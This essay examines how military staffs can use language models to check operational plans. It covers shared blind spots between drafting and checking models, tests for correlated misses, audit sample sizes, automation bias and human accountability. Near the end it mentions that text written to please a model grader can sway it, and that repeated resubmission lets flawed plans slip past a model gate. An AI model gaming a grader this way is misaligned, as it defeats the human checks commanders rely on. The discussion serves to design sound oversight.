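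Giving the checking model different evidence or a different task may help more than using a model from a different developer. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long pieces of work, explains how a model can catch its own errors this way. Several drafts of the same work may contradict each other, which points to a claim worth checking. A model with only one claim to test can also look up a source or redo a sum that it skipped while drafting. For the evacuation, a staff could give the checking model the vehicle records and ask only how many seats the buses have, without showing it the plan's figure. But nobody may think to ask about the bridge. *VeriHarness* acknowledges that shared blind spots can survive when a claim goes unexamined or the available evidence can't settle it. People should therefore write the list of claims to check, or at least add to it.

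### What military networks offer

A headquarters can only choose among models that run on its own network. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The change followed a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude models. Claude models also have the best-documented operational use. US Central Command used them through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

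Eight vendors may supply fewer than eight model families, because a vendor may host or adapt a model that another company trained. A product cleared for a network may also be unavailable to a particular planner. Before paying for a second checker, a staff should ask which model each product uses and whether the developer trained that model on another model's output. On a smaller closed network, the only alternative to the drafting model may be a weaker one.

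### Testing for shared errors

A staff can measure this problem by comparing how often the checking model misses flaws in plans written by the drafting model and in plans written by people. Experts first review both sets of plans, without seeing the checking model's output, and record the flaws they find. The checking model then reviews the same plans. If it misses a larger share of the flaws in the drafting model's plans than of equally difficult flaws in the human plans, the two models probably share mistakes.

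Suppose the checking model misses 27 of 60 flaws in the drafting model's plans (45 percent) and 15 of 60 in the human plans (25 percent). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 37. With half as many flaws in each set, the interval would include zero, so a few plans won't be enough to detect a difference of this size.

The main difficulty is making the model-written and human-written sets of flaws equally hard to detect. One way is to have several other officers review the plans and count how many of them find each flaw. The staff can then match a model's timetable error that two in five officers found with a human's timetable error that the same share found. At least two experts should confirm every flaw, because if one expert wrongly faults a sound point, every model that accepts the point will appear to have missed a flaw.

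Running a checking model from another developer on the same flaws helps to interpret the gap. If the second model misses 28 percent of the drafting model's flaws and 25 percent of the human ones, most of the gap comes from the original pairing, and switching checking models should help. If it misses 42 and 25 percent, switching will achieve little. The drafting model's flaws are then hard for both checking models to find, though not necessarily for officers, and catching them requires different evidence or a human reviewer.

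A gap could also come from self-preference. To check, an officer can copy some of the drafting model's flaws into human-written plans, in the officer's own words. If the checking model still misses them, it can't recognize the flaws themselves. If it catches them, the style of the original plan was probably influencing it.

The result applies only to the models tested, which may soon be replaced. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. A staff that keeps its set of matched flaws can repeat the test in a day whenever either model changes, provided the flaws aren't in the new model's training data.

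## Dividing the review between models, calculation and people

A staff can reduce shared mistakes by checking different parts of a plan in different ways. Software can compute some answers, a model can find others by comparing documents, and a person must judge the rest. The table assigns each part of the evacuation plan's review to one of the three and gives a sign that would show the assignment was wrong.

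| Part of the review | Who does it | Reason | Sign that this was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, distances, fuel and seats | Software | The same figures always give the same answer | The sum is right, but its figures don't match the plan |
| Two units booked for one road or aircraft | Software | It can compare every pair of bookings | Planners find a clash missing from the schedule |
| Contradictions between annexes, or tasks missing from the plan | Model | All the evidence is in the documents | The model misses planted contradictions |
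| Unconfirmed assumptions | A model lists them and a person investigates | A model can notice the gap but can't phone the town council | The list grows and nobody makes the calls |
| Law | A model applies the lawyers' checklist and a lawyer decides | The checklist helps, but models still miss violations | Lawyers find violations in plans the model cleared |
| The adversary | People, with rival readings from a model | No document settles what the militia will do | Planners cite the model's forecast as evidence |
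| Risk and purpose | The commander | Someone must decide what the mission is worth | The commander can explain the choice only by the score |
| Approval | The commander or a higher authority | Only a person can answer for the decision | After a failure, nobody can say who accepted the risk |

Errors can enter when work passes from one row to another. The bus calculation uses figures that a model copies from the plan's text, and if the model copies "four buses" as 14, the timetable will look workable. A planner should check the inputs, even if nobody needs to check the arithmetic.

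### Three ways to use a model on 300 plans

Suppose 300 plans arrive and 60 of them are seriously flawed. The checking model misses 25 percent of the flawed plans and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the sound ones, so it faults 45 flawed plans and 24 sound ones. A person takes 20 minutes to read a plan and, without help, misses 20 percent of the flawed ones. For simplicity, the example assumes that people accept every correct objection, dismiss every false one, and miss flawed plans independently of the model. The first row of the table shows a review by people alone, for comparison with three ways of using the model.

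| Arrangement | Plans people read | Hours | Flawed plans that escape | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 300 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Model reviews first, people see everything | 300 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Model sorts, people see some | 100 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| Model is the gate | 0 | 0 | 15 | 24 |

When people review every plan, they read the 15 flawed plans that the model missed and catch 12 of them, assuming they search as hard after a clean report from the model as they would without one. If the clean report leads them to miss half of the 15, seven or eight flawed plans get through instead of three.

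In the sorting arrangement, people read the 69 plans that the model faulted and the 31 that passed by the smallest margin. The table is based on the assumption that those 31 include five of the 15 flawed plans the model missed, and that people find four of the five. If the margin were unrelated to whether a plan is flawed, the 31 would include only about two flawed plans, and about 13 would go undetected.

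Evidence from exam marking favours sending borderline work to people. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), AI totals for handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97 with human totals but averaged 0.68 marks higher. The study concludes that AI shouldn't replace instructors for students near a grade boundary, where such a difference can change the grade. But a badly flawed plan may also score well, and in Epstein's experiment disagreement within the panel didn't identify the fragile rulings. A staff should test whether flawed plans tend to score near the pass mark before using borderline scores to decide which plans people review.

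According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, used a second model to check AI-written reviews of papers for problems, and people inspected every review it flagged. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it can't catch a problem that the second model misses.

The figure of 15 for the gate covers only one round. Suppose that in each round the drafting model repairs half of the flawed plans the gate rejects, and that it resubmits all rejected plans until they pass. If the gate's verdicts are independent between rounds, 24 of the original 60 flawed plans eventually pass unrepaired.

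### How many passed plans to audit

Under sorting or a gate, people should also read a random sample of the plans that would otherwise go unread. The sample has to include plans with high scores, since those are the ones the model is most confident about. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flawed plan, the staff needs a sample of about

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - dq)}$$

where *q* is the share of passed plans that are flawed and *d* is the chance that an auditor notices the flaw. For the gate above, with auditors who catch 80 percent of flaws, the sample sizes are:

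| Gate's miss rate | Flawed plans among those passed | Plans to audit | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 246 | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 15 of 231 | 57 | 19 |
| 10% | 6 of 222 | 138 | 46 |
| 5% | 3 of 219 | 272 | 91 |

The last sample is larger than the 219 plans that passed, so the staff would have to combine passed plans from several batches. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed from a small batch. The table assumes that 20 percent of the submitted plans are flawed. If fewer are flawed, the same miss rate is harder to detect.

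If none of 57 audited plans is flawed, the gate's miss rate is unlikely to be 25 percent or more. Finding one flawed plan is less informative, because about seven in ten such audits would include at least one even if the miss rate were only 10 percent. Reliably distinguishing a 10 percent miss rate from a 25 percent one takes more than 200 audited plans.

It may be optimistic to assume that auditors catch 80 percent of flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. If auditors catch half the flaws, the sample needed for a 25 percent miss rate rises from 57 to 91. A staff can measure its auditors' catch rate by slipping a few plans with known flaws into the audit.

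### How people respond to machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answers.

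People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. But they counted every change, including changes to the right answer, so the figures measure how willing people were to change their answers rather than how often the AI misled them.

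*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The AI was wrong in about half of these trials, so when it was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

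The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials used to calculate it equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cases where the advice only confirmed the answer the person had already given.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a checking model has been "tested" may defer to it in the same way, so the staff should state the model's miss rate instead.

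The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems when a system raises no alert. Such oversights are probably the greater danger in plan review, because a critic's worst error is leaving out an objection. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so a more consistent critic could make its readers less careful.

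Distrust can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the ship's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve accuracy on average, although the AI alone outperformed most of them. The researchers found that the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

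### When a model's critique helps

Some of the best evidence that critiques help comes from a randomised trial at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in which a model commented on reviews that people had already written. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27 percent of reviewers revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer and, according to evaluators, more informative. More informative reviews don't necessarily catch more flaws, but the CriticGPT experiment, in which people edited a model's list of bugs, suggests that critiques can help with that too. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on scientific papers, found that some caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did.

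*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Whether people see the model's judgment before forming their own matters more when there is no clear right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in quotations from community discussions. Those who saw a model's suggested labels before choosing their own adopted them readily and felt more confident, but they were no faster. When the researchers used these people's labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose, which is another reason to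 hide a model grader's scores from the officers testing it.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influence which issues its human readers consider. For example, an officer who receives eight objections about transport may spend the whole hour on transport and never think about the militia.

People should therefore record a short view before they see the model's, at least on risk and the adversary. A verdict and their three greatest concerns would be enough. They have little reason to do this for a bus timetable, which a calculation can check. The model also shouldn't see the officer's view before giving its own, because that view could influence it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this influence in medicine, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge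 Systems* (2026) found that an earlier score makes a model grader less independent.

Having reviewers write their own verdict before they see the model's is only a partial safeguard. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and some still switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. A reviewer who changes a verdict should have to name the passage or fact that justified the change.

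The software should withhold the critique until the officer has submitted a view, because officers may not follow a written rule. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one. Among those allowed only limited help from one, 36.5 percent reported a forbidden use. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers often broke the rules because of their workload or because they were unsure what was allowed. A staff with 300 plans to review will face both problems.

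Recording a view first also gives officers regular practice at reviewing without help. The evidence that people lose this skill when they use AI routinely is limited but worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no randomised control group, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall. A staff can guard against the same loss by reviewing some plans without a model and tracking how many planted flaws its officers find.

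### Should a model replace the review board?

Speed is the most common argument for wider automation. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, draws on his experience as a staff officer to argue that national security agencies can automate much of their routine work and make better decisions as a result. An essay in *War on the Rocks* argues that AI could also make headquarters smaller, and so easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect. But Canter also warns that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability, and the essay proposes cutting the people who produce information while keeping the experts who can challenge it.

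The essay also qualifies the Air Force's figure of 97 percent viable plans. The tool's vendor had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. In war, an enemy could feed a headquarters decoys and false signals, and a small staff that defers to its software might just process the false picture faster.

Model graders given a lot of freedom change many of their verdicts on a second run, so consistency is a weaker argument for using them than it first appears. A model can apply one rubric to 300 plans without getting tired, but its grades are less consistent than calculations.

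The case for automation is stronger where no human board exists. Garinet and Murphy observe that good red teams need many experienced people, a requirement that is especially hard for small or junior staffs to meet. If the alternative is no review, a critic that finds half the flaws is an improvement, as long as nobody reports its output as a red-team review. A critic also has no career at stake, whereas a captain may hesitate to tell a general that a plan will fail. But somebody still has to take the objection to the general, and the general has to be willing to listen.

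The main objection to replacing the board is about accountability. A commander can question the officers who checked a plan and hold them responsible if they were careless, so the fact that commanders already sign plans they haven't personally checked doesn't answer the objection. Whoever approves a plan also needs the time and evidence to reject it, because naming a responsible person isn't enough. ICML made its reviewers fully responsible for their reviews whatever tools they used, and many still broke the rules.

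A model's approval can also give false assurance. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and they rewarded specific detail and conventional practice, both common in military plans, even where these contained the flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested only two models on scientific papers, concludes that current models may be useful for generating comments under human oversight but are unsuitable as scorers or screeners. This fits the other evidence against letting a model alone decide whether a plan passes. Text written to please a grader can also sway it, and drafters whose plans must pass will learn to write that way.

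Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander of US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that people check all of the command's AI agents' work for now, and that it gives agents more independence as they prove themselves (MeriTalk, 2026). On the same panel, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, warned against letting fear slow adoption, since adversaries may use the same technology. Giving agents more independence gradually addresses part of his concern. But human checkers are likely to become less careful after a long run of good results, so a command that loosens its checks should keep auditing a random sample.

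### What official policy requires

Official texts deal more with human judgement in general than with reviewing plans. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) by October 2024. It is not legally binding and covers military AI broadly. The passage that Kahn and colleagues quote urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

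A May 2025 draft from the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn and colleagues also cite the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023) among the national policies meant to ensure human oversight of the use of force. The directive covers autonomy in weapon systems, so it doesn't settle how a staff should review a plan written by a language model.

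None of these provisions requires people to read a set number of plans or forbids a model from sorting them, so a headquarters has to write those rules itself. Major American plans still go through the existing approval process, but a signature at the end doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the plan.

### Stating how a plan was graded

Epstein proposes that anyone publishing results from a model grader include an eight-item statement. The version below adapts that statement to the review of the 300 plans, with invented entries.

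| Item | What the staff might write |
|---|---|
| Method | The grader may move a calculated score by one point if it cites a passage. If it can't decide, the plan goes to a person |
| Grader | Model, version, provider and settings, and whether it could use tools |
| Rubric and order | Full text attached. Plans in random order |
| Agreement between graders | Another developer's model changed 12% of verdicts |
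| Grader's share of the score | 3 of 20 points |
| Human audit | Two officers read 57 of the 231 passed plans without seeing the scores and faulted four |
| Verdicts behind each conclusion | "Most plans lack transport" rests on 300 verdicts, and "Plan 212 is best" on three |
| Noise floor | A second run changed 6% of verdicts |

Most of the items on Epstein's list come from records that the staff should already have, though the noise floor requires a second run. Plan reviewers should also report the miss and false alarm rates on plans with known flaws, and whether officers recorded their own views first. Epstein's list understandably has no error rates, because his exercise had no correct answers. His own statement reports no human audit, and he didn't record the exact model versions.

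Epstein would work out the grader's share by putting everything that can be checked mechanically into a ledger and leaving the rest to the grader. If the grader controls 15 percent of the score, or 3 points out of 20, replacing the grader can change a plan's total by at most 3 points. That can still change which plan wins, since the hill road plan scored 14 and the river plan 13. A small share isn't always a good sign, because a staff could get one by giving more points to seats and fuel and fewer to the militia's likely response, which would make the score more reproducible but less useful to the commander.
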